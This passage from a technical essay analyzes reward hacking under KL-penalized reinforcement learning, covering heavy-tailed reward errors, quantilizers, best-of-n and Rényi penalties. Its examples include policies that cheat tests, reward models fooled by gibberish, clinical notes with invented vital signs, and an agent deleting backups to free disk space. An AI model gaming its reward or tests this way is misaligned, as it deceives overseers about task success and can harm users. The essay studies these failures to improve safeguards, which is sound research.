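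Kwa and colleagues state this theorem for light-tailed V and X, but letting β fall to zero also requires the reference model's averages of exp(V/β) and exp(X/β) to be finite for every positive β. Normal and bounded quantities meet this condition, but quantities with an exponential tail don't. If V is normal with a standard deviation of 1 and X has the exponential tail e^−t, the penalized objective has no maximum when β is 1 or less. Under a KL budget, average true utility never rises by more than 1 point, however large the budget, and nearly all further gains in reward are error.

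*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for agents that learn under a KL penalty with a somewhat wrong model of the reward, but it still assumes light-tailed noise and leaves heavy tails to future work.

### What happens to a quantilizer

The problem extends beyond KL divergence. A quantilizer in effect accepts only outputs with a proxy reward above some threshold t. If error and utility are independent, an output with true utility v passes when its error exceeds t − v, so better outputs pass more often. How much more often depends on the error's tail:

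- With a normal error of standard deviation 1 and a threshold of 10, an output with a utility of 2 is about 80 million times as likely to pass as one with a utility of 0.
- With an exponential error, it is 7.4 times as likely to pass at any high threshold.
- With the power law, it is about twice as likely to pass at a threshold of 10, but only 0.6% more likely at a threshold of 1,000.

As the threshold rises, selection under the power law stops favoring good outputs over mediocre ones, so average true utility falls back to the reference model's. The proof by Kwa and colleagues covers subexponential errors, a large class of heavy-tailed errors for which the sum of two independent draws exceeds a very high level about twice as often as a single draw. It also requires utility's tail to be lighter than the error's by somewhat more than a factor of t. Otherwise, rare outputs with very high true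 utility could keep the average high.

The next table shows how much a quantilizer raises average true utility when utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The two errors have the same variance and are independent of utility.

| q | Gain with normal error | Gain with power-law error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| 0.001 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| One in a million | 3.7 | 0.03 |

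At q = 0.1, the designers could not tell from the results which kind of error they had. At q = one in a million, the quantilizer with the power-law error gains only 0.03 points of utility. Taylor's cost bound still holds, but it allows an expected cost up to a million times the reference model's. The best q in this example is about 0.08.

A high correlation between the proxy and the goal gives little protection. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes a goal spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a proxy with a small power-law error. In this setting, the proxy and the goal can become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring candidates once the fraction selected is about as small as the ratio of the error's standard deviation to the goal's. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99, that fraction is 14%.

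Kwa and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated best-of-n with independent utility and error, for n up to 65,536. True utility kept rising when errors were normally distributed. For most of the heavy-tailed distributions, it rose at first, then began to fall when n reached about 100 or 1,000. Selection never raised true utility noticeably when errors followed the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its mean is infinite.

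### Would training find these policies?

The central theorem shows that bad policies exist but gives no reason to expect training to find them. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this and think training with a fixed penalty would more likely increase both reward and divergence, which might allow true utility to grow as well.

Extreme rewards are hard to discover. If F(t) = t^−3, the reference model has to write about a billion replies to get one reward above 1,000. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example about data selection that suggests a simple way to build a low-divergence policy by sampling. The policy usually returns an ordinary reply, but with probability 1/ln(n) it returns the best of n. Its KL divergence stays below 1 nat however large n is. With the stretched exponential tail, a million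 samples would add about 15 points to the average reward, and a trillion would add about 29. The gain has no limit, but doubling it requires roughly squaring the number of samples.

The difficulty would remain even if training used exact gradients instead of sampling. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) study policy gradient training, the usual kind of reinforcement learning for language models. They prove that if two reward functions differ only on outputs that are initially improbable enough, training on either one gives nearly the same policy. An exact gradient includes every output, but it still weights each one by its probability.

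If the error is twice as large, the outputs must be half as likely, and the maximum allowed probability shrinks exponentially as training continues. Shang and colleagues also assume that rewards lie between −1 and 1 and use a simplified policy with a single prompt. Their result implies that training is unlikely to jump straight to an isolated, extremely rare text, but it is less reassuring if the policy can reach extreme rewards gradually.

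Kwa and colleagues deliberately produced this failure in Pythia 1B, a small language model. They trained it on a proxy reward with two parts: the score from a reward model, which stood in for true utility, and a heavy-tailed error based on how often the word "the" appeared. They adjusted the KL penalty during training to aim for a divergence of 0.5. Midway through, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its replies with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. They note that the result depends on the training settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

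Zhang and colleagues ran a broader test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and a KL penalty. They raised the size of each proxy reward to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign, which stretches the tail without changing the ranking of any two replies. They then scored the results with a stronger reward model that was not used in training. As the policy moved away from the reference model, the proxy reward generally kept rising, while the stronger model's score rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties, which punish large probability ratios more than KL does, the stronger model's score leveled off. A quantilizer would have behaved identically with and without the stretching, because it uses only the ranking.

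Both experiments show that a KL penalty can fail to stop ordinary training from exploiting a heavy-tailed reward. But the researchers added the heavy tails deliberately, and the policies did not match the theorem's construction, in which the divergence shrinks to zero and almost every reply looks normal. A model trained by sampling would also have to encounter the extreme rewards before it could exploit them, so developers who log rewards could notice them as outliers. That safeguard would be weaker for an agent that could work out which actions earn extreme rewards without trying them in training.

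Kwa and colleagues also give a reason to expect poor results from strong optimization under a fixed limit on KL divergence. Suppose the policy can use divergence to improve its ordinary replies, exploit the reward error more often, or make those exploits more extreme. Once the exploits contribute a million points on average, halving their frequency would lose half a million, while giving up the improvement in ordinary replies would lose only a few. The optimizer therefore does better by letting ordinary replies return to the reference model's level and using the freed divergence for more extreme exploits. If the training objective levels off at high average rewards, the policy gains little from more reward and can improve its score by reducing divergence, which also brings true utility back toward the reference level.

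### Heavy-tailed utility

True utility may also be heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, whose designers care about profit, since financial returns are heavy-tailed. When true utility is heavy-tailed, a KL budget no longer limits its average, and a high proxy reward may reflect real success.

If true utility and error are independent, very high rewards come mostly from whichever has the heavier tail. When that is utility, the small shift in probability that made the proxy dangerous is beneficial. Suppose the chance that utility exceeds t is t^−2 and the chance that the error exceeds t is t^−3. Utility is then about 1,000 times as likely as the error to exceed 1,000, so nearly all outputs with rewards that high are really that good. Raising the chance of a utility above 1,000 to 1% would add about 20 points of average utility, with a KL divergence of only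 0.08 nats.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove a general version for power laws. If the goal has the heavier tail, its correlation with the proxy among the top candidates tends to 1 as selection becomes stricter. If the error has the heavier tail, the correlation becomes negative, but sometimes only under extreme selection. In one example with a small error, the harm became strong only when they selected about one candidate in 4 million. Experiments with moderate optimization could easily miss such a failure.

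### Errors that depend on utility

The independence assumption is probably the weakest part of the positive results. An answer written to manipulate its judge may be bad and get a high score for the same reason. An elaborate plan may have larger effects, good or bad, and be harder to evaluate.

If the error is independent of true utility, selecting for high proxy reward can't lower average true utility below the reference model's. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart*, an appendix with proofs about selection, gives a short argument. For any fixed error, an output is selected only if its true utility is high enough, and removing the outputs with lower utility can't reduce the average. Since this holds for every value of the error, it holds overall.

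Even when errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of true utility, optimizing the proxy reward can fail to keep raising true utility. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true utility is normal with a standard deviation of 1. When utility lies between −1 and 1, the error is normal with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 2. Otherwise the error is exactly zero. A very high proxy reward then almost always comes from a large error on an output with utility between −1 and 1, because a large error is much more common than an equally large utility. Kwa and colleagues print the limit of average true utility as 0, but it is 1, because outputs with utility near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given proxy reward. Their conclusion still holds, since average true utility never rises above a modest level, whereas an independent normal error would let it grow without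 limit. A KL penalty leads to the same limit of 1 as β falls.

Selecting for high scores can do worse than choosing at random, even if the error averages zero. *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* describes an error that is equally likely to be positive or negative and grows rapidly in size as true utility gets worse. Half of the worst outcomes then receive very high scores, so selecting for high scores favors them.

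The error in that example varies much more for bad outcomes than for good ones, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that selecting on a proxy can fail without this difference. In their example, the error has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of utility, but its tail becomes slightly heavier as utility gets worse. Average utility falls toward minus infinity as selection becomes stricter, because the most extreme errors come from the worst outcomes. Checking a proxy's average error and variance at each level of utility would not reveal the problem.

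Dependence between the goal and the error is sometimes harmless. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) proves that if the two are jointly normal and the goal has the larger variance, stricter selection raises the average goal without limit, even when they are correlated. The paper also constructs a heavy-tailed error that tends to be larger when the goal is smaller, and selection then drives the goal to its minimum. In these examples, the goal falls faster when the error's tail is lighter, so the weight of the tail alone doesn't determine how much harm optimization does.

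Dependence between reward error and true utility may explain the overoptimization that Gao's team observed. Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed rewards in the models they examined, and light-tailed errors should not make true utility fall if they are independent of it. They suspect that the replies with the largest errors have features that make them bad. They also say that Gao's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors.

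## Whether real reward errors have heavy tails

Whether a KL penalty can fail in the way Kwa and colleagues describe depends on how often extreme reward errors occur. For most tasks, researchers can't measure these errors directly because they don't know the true utility, so they measure the proxy reward instead. If the proxy reward has a light tail, the error probably does too, although utility and error could in principle both have heavy tails that cancel out.

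The scores that open reward models give ordinary text appear to have light tails. This offers limited reassurance, because optimization can find text that scores far higher than anything in an ordinary sample, and because true utility can fall even when errors are light-tailed.

### Measuring a tail

A quantile plot compares a sample with a reference distribution such as the normal. Researchers sort the values and plot each one against the value that the reference distribution predicts for that rank. With 30,000 values and a normal reference, they plot the largest against a value about four standard deviations above the mean. Normal data form a straight line, and data with a heavier upper tail bend upward at the right-hand end. Very heavy tails are easy to see. In *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025), 10,000 draws from a normal distribution spanned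 less than 10, while 10,000 from a heavy-tailed distribution included values around 400.

The Hill estimator condenses the tail into a number called the tail index. It takes the k largest values and averages ln(value/cutoff), where the cutoff is the next-largest value. For a power law F(t) = t^−a, the average is about 1/a at any high cutoff. For a light tail, it shrinks toward zero as the cutoff rises, but slowly. With unlimited data, the estimator would give these results:

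| Distribution | From the top 1% of values | From the top 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Exponential | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| Stretched exponential, F(t) = e^(−√t) | 0.37 | 0.20 |
| Power law, F(t) = t^−3 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The stretched exponential is heavy enough for catastrophic Goodhart, yet its tail index also tends to zero. A low estimate is therefore evidence against a power law but not against every heavy tail. A higher cutoff separates the distributions better but leaves fewer values to average. For example, the top 0.01% of 30,000 values is only three. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) describes this trade-off between bias and variance. The estimate also changes if we add a constant to every score, even though the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary.

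*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows that such estimates can easily mislead. Zhou scored the toxicity of text from four language models and estimated tail indices by a related method. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to one model's inputs seemed to raise its tail index from 0.69 to 0.97, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. Zhou calculates that detecting a difference of 0.1 requires at least 1,570 values beyond the cutoff for each model, or about 31,000 prompts if the cutoff is the top 5%.

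The toxicity scores Zhou studied were probabilities between 0 and 1, so they can't have heavy tails. Yet even with 30,000 prompts, their estimated tail indices were between 0.9 and 1.2, which would normally indicate an extremely heavy tail. When Zhou converted the scores to log-odds, which have no upper limit, the tails looked light. Zhou didn't study reward errors, but the same mistakes are possible with any learned score.

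A sample of 1,000 rewards, like a record of 1,000 human actions, reveals little about events much rarer than one in 1,000. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove a bound that helps to show when this matters. Suppose two reward models differ only in which outputs they place in the top fraction δ. The average true utility of best-of-n then differs between the two models by at most nδ times the range of utility. If δ is one in a million, the difference for best-of-100 is at most 0.01% of the range. For best-of-n with a million samples, it could be 63%. As calculated earlier, a policy with a KL budget of 10 nats can also produce such rare outputs often enough to make a difference that large.

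### Tests on open reward models

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a small one based on Pythia 1.4B and the medium-sized Starling 7B-alpha. They generated 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens and had the chatbot Llama 7B-chat write 16,000 texts of up to 133 tokens. The paper's method description lists Pythia and Llama 7B-chat as the models that scored the random sequences, but a figure caption and the results name Starling instead of Llama. Starling is more plausible, because Llama 7B-chat is not a reward model.

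The Pythia model's scores for random tokens looked approximately normal, and so did Starling's scores for Llama's texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were harder to classify. Their upper tail was heavier than a normal distribution's, one outlier stood out on the exponential plot, and the Hill estimate was about 0.2 over part of its range. As the table shows, an exponential tail can produce a similar estimate. Kwa and colleagues gave more weight to the Llama texts because a chatbot is a more realistic reference model than a random token generator.

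They also ran an automated search for token sequences with high Starling scores. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's own texts, and Llama would write it with a probability of about e^−1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise copied Llama would have

KL divergence ≈ 0.01 · (1,340 + ln 0.01) ≈ 13.4 nats

gain in average reward ≈ 0.01 · (2.24 − 0.33) ≈ 0.019.

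The paper reports a gain of 0.026, which comes from adding the two scores instead of subtracting them. Both this figure and the correct difference are tiny. If the scores were normally distributed, a quantilizer with the same divergence would raise the average reward by nearly five standard deviations.

Kwa and colleagues concluded that the tails were consistent with light-tailed error. They could not rule out a worse exploit because they tried very few of the more than 10^2,000 possible token sequences.

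Later studies of ordinary outputs had similar results. *BEACON* (2025) found that scores from a Nemotron reward model were roughly normally distributed, with outliers on occasional prompts. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined the scores that a stronger reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, gave to a small language model's attempts at competition mathematics. In nine sets of outputs, the top 20% of scores closely followed a normal curve.

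The same Skywork model can score gibberish far above good answers. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) used optimization to find meaningless text that the model scored highly. Text from the two versions of the attack averaged 33.6 and 43.8, while reference answers from GPT-5 averaged 17.5. At the time, the model ranked first on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models.

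These results are compatible, because a sample of ordinary answers contains no gibberish and so can't show how the reward model scores it. Catastrophic Goodhart depends on how likely the reference model is to write gibberish. If gibberish were as unlikely as the best sequence from the search by Kwa and colleagues, using it 1% of the time would still add 13 nats of KL divergence, and would raise reward by about 0.26 over answers as good as GPT-5's. A KL penalty discourages this exploit, but many developers now train reasoning models without one.

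The tail can also become heavier during training. Zhang, Li and colleagues, who tested Rényi penalties, trained a policy against the Skywork model with a KL penalty, in a setup designed to let it find meaningless high-scoring text. The upper tail of the policy's scores grew heavier than a normal distribution's, and a second reward model's rating of the same outputs rose and then fell. This heavy tail came from flaws in the reward model, whereas in the experiments described earlier the researchers had added it themselves. But an ordinary chatbot would hardly ever write such text, so the result shows only that such tails can arise.

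### How utility can fall when tails are light

In 2023, Gao's team published overoptimization curves for reward models that were small even then. In these curves, real reward rises at first and later falls. Kwa and colleagues take the rise as support for KL limits, since it suggests that a reward model's errors do little harm near the starting model. If the tails are light, the fall suggests that the errors depend on true utility. Later research has identified a likely form of this dependence, in which errors vary more among bad outputs than among good ones.

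*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) describes a reward model that scored one wrong answer at the 99.8th percentile, apparently because the answer was long and full of mathematical steps. Other wrong answers may be obviously bad and score very low, so the scores of wrong answers can spread widely in both directions. Drawing more answers makes it more likely that one of them is wrong but scores high.

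Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, work out the consequences for best-of-n. Suppose the scores of correct and wrong answers both follow normal distributions. Correct answers score higher on average, but wrong answers have the larger standard deviation. For either group, the highest of n scores is roughly

average + standard deviation · √(2 ln n).

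When n is small, the higher average usually lets a correct answer win. As n grows, the second term matters more, and the best wrong answer catches up. Setting the two highest scores equal gives the turnover point:

n* = exp((mean gap)² / (2 · (spread gap)²))

The mean gap is how much higher correct answers score on average, and the spread gap is how much larger the standard deviation of scores is for wrong answers. With a mean gap of 1 and a spread gap of 0.5, n* is e², or about 7. With the same mean gap and a spread gap of 0.25, n* is e⁸, or about 3,000. Well beyond n*, accuracy falls toward zero, even though neither distribution has a heavy tail.

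The formula is rough, especially for small n. For seven normal draws, it gives a maximum 1.97 standard deviations above the average, but the true figure is 1.35. It also leaves out the proportion of answers that are correct, and accuracy doesn't peak exactly at n*.

Yano and colleagues then examined real scores from six open reward models. Their data covered 2,878 combinations of a problem and a language model, with 10,000 answers for each. In about 71% of cases, correct answers had a higher average score and wrong answers had a wider spread of scores.

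How soon this matters varies widely. When one Skywork model scored Llama 3's answers to grade-school mathematics problems, correct answers averaged 6.4 with a standard deviation of 1.48, and wrong answers averaged 2.5 with a standard deviation of 2.74. The formula puts the turnover at about 120 answers. When the same reward model scored an older language model's answers to harder problems, the two standard deviations were nearly equal, and the turnover was beyond any n that a developer could use. These figures pool many problems, but the formula applies to one problem at a time. In the grade-school example, the scores of wrong answers also had a longer tail on the low side, so some of their extra spread came from answers with very low scores, which are never selected.

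On the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking, accuracy with this reward model fell from 15.7% with 32 answers to 4.9% with 8,192. Across all the problems, accuracy rose from 33.5% to 39.5%. They also tested a rule that estimates the turnover from the scores alone and stops sampling once n passes it. With a limit of 8,192 answers, the rule raised accuracy on the hacked problems from 4.9% to 8.6%, left overall accuracy almost unchanged and saved 28% of the computation.

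Gui and colleagues prove a related result for continuous utility. If the error is normally distributed but its standard deviation depends on true utility, then as n grows, the average utility of best-of-n approaches the level at which the error varies most. To reach a very high score s, an output needs an error of about s/σ standard deviations, where σ is the error's standard deviation at that output's utility. The log probability of such an error is about −s²/(2σ²). Higher utility also makes a score of s more likely, but it changes the log probability only in proportion to s, so a larger σ matters more when s is high enough. If the error varies most among the worst outputs, best-of-n eventually does worse than choosing at random. In their simulations, this kind of error could make true utility fall even when the proxy's ranking accuracy was 83%.

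Gui and colleagues found few such failures in real data. In public sets of 32 answers per prompt on five tasks, all the failures were in code generation. In another test, with 256 answers to each mathematics problem, no reward model showed a statistically clear decline in accuracy when given both the question and the answer. One did when given only the answers, with accuracy peaking at n = 4 and falling 6 percentage points by n = 256. Yano and colleagues probably found more hacking because they drew up to 8,192 answers and looked separately at the problems where accuracy fell, which an average over a whole task can hide.

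### Profit and other rewards from the world

An agent's reward might come from a real-world outcome, such as a trading agent's profit, instead of from a learned reward model. Kwa and colleagues argue that because heavy tails are so common in the real world, future rewards may have heavy-tailed errors even if current reward models don't.

Heavy-tailed profits are helpful if they are real, but recorded profit can differ enormously from real value. A firm that sells insurance against a market crash records a profit in every year without one. An agent rewarded annually could learn to sell as much of this insurance as possible. Each contract would increase its reward while adding to a future loss that the reward doesn't yet include.

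It would be hard to tell from data whether utility or error has the heavier tail. In the earlier example, utility has a t^−2 tail and the error a t^−3 tail, so their tail indices are 1/2 and 1/3. By Zhou's formula, telling these apart takes at least 1,100 values of each beyond the cutoff, or about 23,000 outcomes if the top 5% lie beyond it. The designers would also need to know the true utility of every outcome.

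### Exploiting a pass-or-fail reward

A reward of 1 for passing a test and 0 for failing can't have a heavy tail, but a policy can still exploit it. The optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplies the probability of every passing output by the same factor, so it keeps the reference model's ratio of exploits to honest solutions.

Suppose the reference model solves an easy programming task honestly one time in five and cheats the tests one time in 1,000. Exploits then make up 0.5% of its passing outputs, and a KL penalty keeps the share at that level. On a harder task that the model solves honestly once in a million attempts, the same rate of cheating makes 99.9% of its passing outputs exploits. A policy can then pass every time with a KL divergence of only 6.9 nats, almost always by cheating. A bounded reward therefore gives the least protection on tasks that the reference model rarely solves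 honestly.

Learned rewards between 0 and 1 can fail more completely. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) reports training runs against two process reward models, which score the reasoning in a solution as well as its result. In one run, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 training steps while accuracy fell to 0%. In the other, the average reward rose from 0.25 to 0.64. Rephrasing the solutions without changing their mathematical content lowered the average to 0.47, so over 40% of the gain came from style.

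### Labeling the outputs that optimization will favor

Human labels can correct a flawed reward, but labels on typical outputs rarely reveal the errors that optimization will exploit. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) proposes envelope sampling, a better way to choose which outputs to label. The method assumes that developers have a cheap judge, such as a language model, and can afford a few expert labels. They use the labels to correct the judge, then train a policy against the corrected judge with a KL penalty.

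Dandapanthula and colleagues measure the result by its shortfall, which is how much worse the policy does on the penalized objective than a policy trained on the true reward. With β as the penalty strength, they prove that

shortfall ≤ (1/(2β)) · coverage factor · variance of the judge's remaining error.

The variance is over the distribution from which developers draw outputs to label. The coverage factor is the largest ratio between an output's probability under the trained policy, or any policy between it and the ideal one, and its probability in that distribution. If developers label ordinary outputs and training makes a rare output 10,000 times as likely, the coverage factor is at least 10,000, so even a small remaining error could do a lot of harm.

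The envelope distribution keeps the worst-case coverage factor as small as possible. To construct it, the developers consider every policy that could result from a reward close to the judge's, give each output the highest probability it has under any of these policies, and rescale so that the probabilities sum to one. In practice, they can train a policy against the uncorrected judge, sample from it, and randomly discard some samples, keeping the policy's less probable outputs more often.

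Dandapanthula and colleagues tested the method on trivia questions for which a user had suggested a wrong answer. The original model chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time, but the judge gave higher scores to answers that agreed with the user, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. They then replaced the judge's score with the true one for every answer they labeled. After 256 labels, the error rate was still above 33% when the answers were drawn from the original model, but 2.1% when they were drawn from the envelope. Labeling all 116 possible answers took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the original model.

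In a more realistic test, a model wrote clinical notes from conversations between doctors and patients. The judge rewarded complete notes, which encouraged the model to invent vital signs such as blood pressure. The researchers labeled eight notes and had another language model rewrite the judge's instructions based on the labels. Training then raised the share of notes with three or more invented vital signs from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes came from the original model, but lowered it to 1.0% when they came from the envelope.

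In this test, the envelope labels helped mostly by avoiding the harm that ordinary labels caused. On a quality scale from 0 to 1, training with the envelope labels raised the notes' score only from 0.651 to 0.658, while training with ordinary labels lowered it to 0.563. The "expert" labels came from a stronger language model, not physicians.

Envelope sampling requires developers to train a policy on the flawed reward or approximate one. This is reasonable for clinical notes that nobody will use, but riskier for an agent whose exploits do harm as soon as it tries them. The derivation also assumes that the judge's errors stay within a fixed range, which excludes the unbounded errors behind catastrophic Goodhart. With only a few labels, developers will mostly see exploits that the policy produces fairly often.

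## Stricter penalties and bounded rewards

Better labels correct only the reward errors that developers sample. Developers can also limit what a policy gains from the extreme errors that remain, either by penalizing large probability ratios more heavily than KL does or by capping the reward for any single output.

### Chi-squared and Rényi divergences

KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself and subtracts one:

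χ²(P‖R) = sum over all actions a of P(a) · P(a)/R(a) − 1

If a policy makes an action a million times as likely, the KL penalty uses the natural logarithm of that ratio, about 14, while the chi-squared penalty uses the ratio itself, so chi-squared penalizes the change far more.

Rényi divergences form a family with an adjustable order α above 1:

D_α(P‖R) = 1/(α − 1) · ln(sum of P(a) · (P(a)/R(a))^(α − 1))

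At order 2, the Rényi divergence equals ln(1 + χ²). It approaches KL divergence as the order falls toward 1. As the order grows without limit, it approaches the logarithm of the largest probability ratio, which a quantilizer caps. For the same two distributions, a higher order never gives a smaller divergence. When the AI with the full disk raises its chance of deleting the backups from 1% to 10%, the divergence is 0.14 nats under KL, 0.60 at order 2 and 2.3 in the limit.

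Suppose an event has probability p under the reference model and x under the anchored policy. As with KL, sorting all outcomes into "the event happened" and "it did not" can only lower the divergence. A policy with an order-2 budget of D nats therefore satisfies

x²/p + (1 − x)²/(1 − p) ≤ e^D.

Dropping the second term gives x ≤ √(p · e^D). For a one-in-a-million event and a budget of 10 nats, the bound is √(0.022), or about 15%. The same budget allows 76% under KL and 2.2% under a cap on ratios. At order α, the limit is (p · e^D)^((α − 1)/α).

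| Probability under the reference model | Most that 10 nats allows at order 2 | At order 4 |
|---|---|---|
| One in a million | 15% | 5.7% |
| One in a billion | 0.47% | 0.032% |
| One in a trillion | 0.015% | 0.00018% |

To keep the chance of a catastrophe below 1% with this order-2 budget, the reference model must cause it less than about once in 220 million decisions. Developers could conceivably check this demanding requirement, unlike the one in 10^436 that KL requires.

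The stricter limit applies to good actions too. If the reference model solves a hard problem once in a billion attempts, a policy with an order-2 budget of 10 nats can solve it at most 0.47% of the time.

If a policy always takes one particular action, its divergence from the reference model is ln(1/p) at every order, where p is the probability that the reference model takes that action. A limit of ten nats therefore allows a policy, at any order, to always take an action that the reference model takes once in 22,000 tries.

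### How the optimal policies differ

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies each reference probability by an exponential of the proxy reward. To find the optimum under a chi-squared penalty of strength β, consider moving a little probability from one action to another. At the optimum this can't help, so U(a) − 2β · P(a)/R(a) must have the same value t for every action the policy takes. Rearranging gives

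P(a)/R(a) = (U(a) − t)/(2β),

or zero if the reward is below t. The ratio grows in a straight line with the reward. Zhang and colleagues prove the general result for a Rényi budget, in which the ratio is proportional to (U(a) − t)^(1/(α − 1)) above the threshold and zero below it. At order 3, the ratio grows with the square root of U(a) − t. At very high orders, the exponent is close to zero and every action above the threshold gets nearly the same ratio, as in a quantilizer.

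The next table compares the two optimal policies for the five responses to a full disk. Both policies have an average proxy reward of about 6.9.

| Action | Proxy reward | Reference probability | KL-optimal | Chi-squared-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the administrator | 5 | 60% | 19% | 0 |
| Compress old logs | 6 | 25% | 22% | 42% |
| Move files to another disk | 7 | 10% | 23% | 33% |
| Clear temporary files | 8 | 4.9% | 31% | 24% |
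| Delete the backups | 10 | 0.1% | 4.7% | 0.8% |

If deleting the backups has a true utility of −90 and the proxy is accurate for every other action, average true utility is 5.5 under the reference model, 2.1 under the KL-optimal policy and 6.0 under the chi-squared-optimal policy.

The improvement follows from the shape of the policy. As long as the threshold is no higher than the lowest reward, a chi-squared penalty changes the average of any quantity in proportion to its covariance with the proxy reward under the reference model. If the proxy is positively correlated with true utility, average true utility must therefore rise. Under a KL penalty, the change depends instead on the covariance with the exponential of the reward, which a few very high scores can dominate.

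With a weaker penalty, the threshold rises and the chi-squared policy gives some actions zero probability, so this argument no longer applies. Those actions can include precautions. In the table, where the threshold is exactly 5, the chi-squared policy never asks the administrator. KL tilting never reduces an action's probability to zero.

### How heavy a tail each order can handle

Let σ be the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the reference model. The gain in average reward is the sum of R(a) · (P(a)/R(a) − 1) · (U(a) − mean), and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

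gain in average reward ≤ σ · √χ²(P‖R).

A small chi-squared budget therefore allows only a small gain, even with a heavy tail. For the power law F(t) = t^−3, σ is 0.87. One policy described earlier added 15 points with a KL divergence of 0.0024 nats, by making rewards above 100,000 occur 0.01% of the time. Its order-2 divergence is 16 nats, whereas an order-2 budget of 0.0024 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.04 points.

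The inequality gives no bound if the variance is infinite, and catastrophic Goodhart then returns. Suppose the chance of a reward above t is F(t) = t^−1.5, so the reward has a finite average but an infinite variance. Raising the chance of a reward above 100 million from one in a trillion to one in 20 million adds 15 points to the average, with an order-2 divergence of only 0.0025 nats. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence.

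In general, order α requires the reward's size, raised to the power α/(α − 1), to have a finite average. Statisticians call this average a moment.

| Order | Moment that must be finite | Power laws t^−a that qualify |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11th | a above 11 |
| 1.5 | 3rd | a above 3 |
| 2 | 2nd (finite variance) | a above 2 |
| 4 | 4/3 | a above 4/3 |
| No upper limit (cap on ratios) | 1st (finite average) | a above 1 |

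Stretched exponentials have finite moments of every order, so any order above 1 works for them. Zhang and colleagues prove an explicit limit on the reward gain for these tails, but not for power laws. The limit stays above zero even when the divergence is zero, so it rules out unlimited gains but doesn't guarantee that a small budget keeps the gain small.

These results assume a fixed limit on divergence, and they may not hold if developers instead subtract β times a Rényi divergence from the average reward. Under the t^−3 power law, a policy that always gets a reward above 1,000 averages 1,500 points, and its divergence is 20.7 nats at every order. With β = 1, the penalty is only 20.7 points, and raising the threshold increases the objective without limit, just as with a KL penalty. Penalizing χ² itself instead of its logarithm avoids this, because the same policy has a χ² of about a billion.

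### A guarantee based on correlation

A limit on proxy reward doesn't ensure that true utility improves. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove a bound that can. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r above zero under a base policy, which plays the role of the reference model. With both gains measured in standard deviations under that policy, they show that

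true gain ≥ (1/r) · (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) · χ²)).

We can show this by rescaling both rewards to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder's average can rise by at most √χ², so the remainder can add at most √(1 − r²) · √χ² to the proxy's average. Any gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

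If r is 0.8 and χ² is 1, a policy that raises the proxy by 0.9 standard deviations raises the true reward by at least 0.375 standard deviations. The bound becomes useless far from the base policy. A policy that always takes a one-in-a-million action has a χ² of about a million, so the proxy would have to rise by more than 600 standard deviations for the bound to guarantee any improvement.

Designers also need to know r, the correlation between proxy reward and true utility, and rare disasters make it hard to estimate. In the server example, r is 0.12, entirely because of deletions, which the reference model makes once in 1,000 decisions. A sample of 500 decisions has a 61% chance of containing no deletions, and the correlation in such a sample is exactly 1. The penalty strength that the theorem suggests is proportional to √(1 − r²), so designers who relied on such a sample would use no penalty.

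### Penalizing actions or penalizing visits

Laidlaw and colleagues measure divergence between the states and actions that two policies visit, whereas the usual penalty compares the probabilities of actions in each state. The two measures are equivalent for a chatbot that answers a single prompt, but they can differ greatly over a long task. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks close to the base policy action by action, but it takes the patient's blood glucose far outside the healthy range.

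Nobody can compute the divergence between visits directly in a complex environment, so Laidlaw and colleagues train a second network to distinguish the two policies' visits and estimate the ratios from its output. They compared the penalties in five environments:

- In a traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short commutes. Without a penalty, the autonomous cars blocked highway on-ramps so that traffic on the highway moved faster.
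- In a pandemic simulation, the proxy left out the political cost of some decisions.
- In the diabetes simulation, the proxy gave priority to saving money on insulin.
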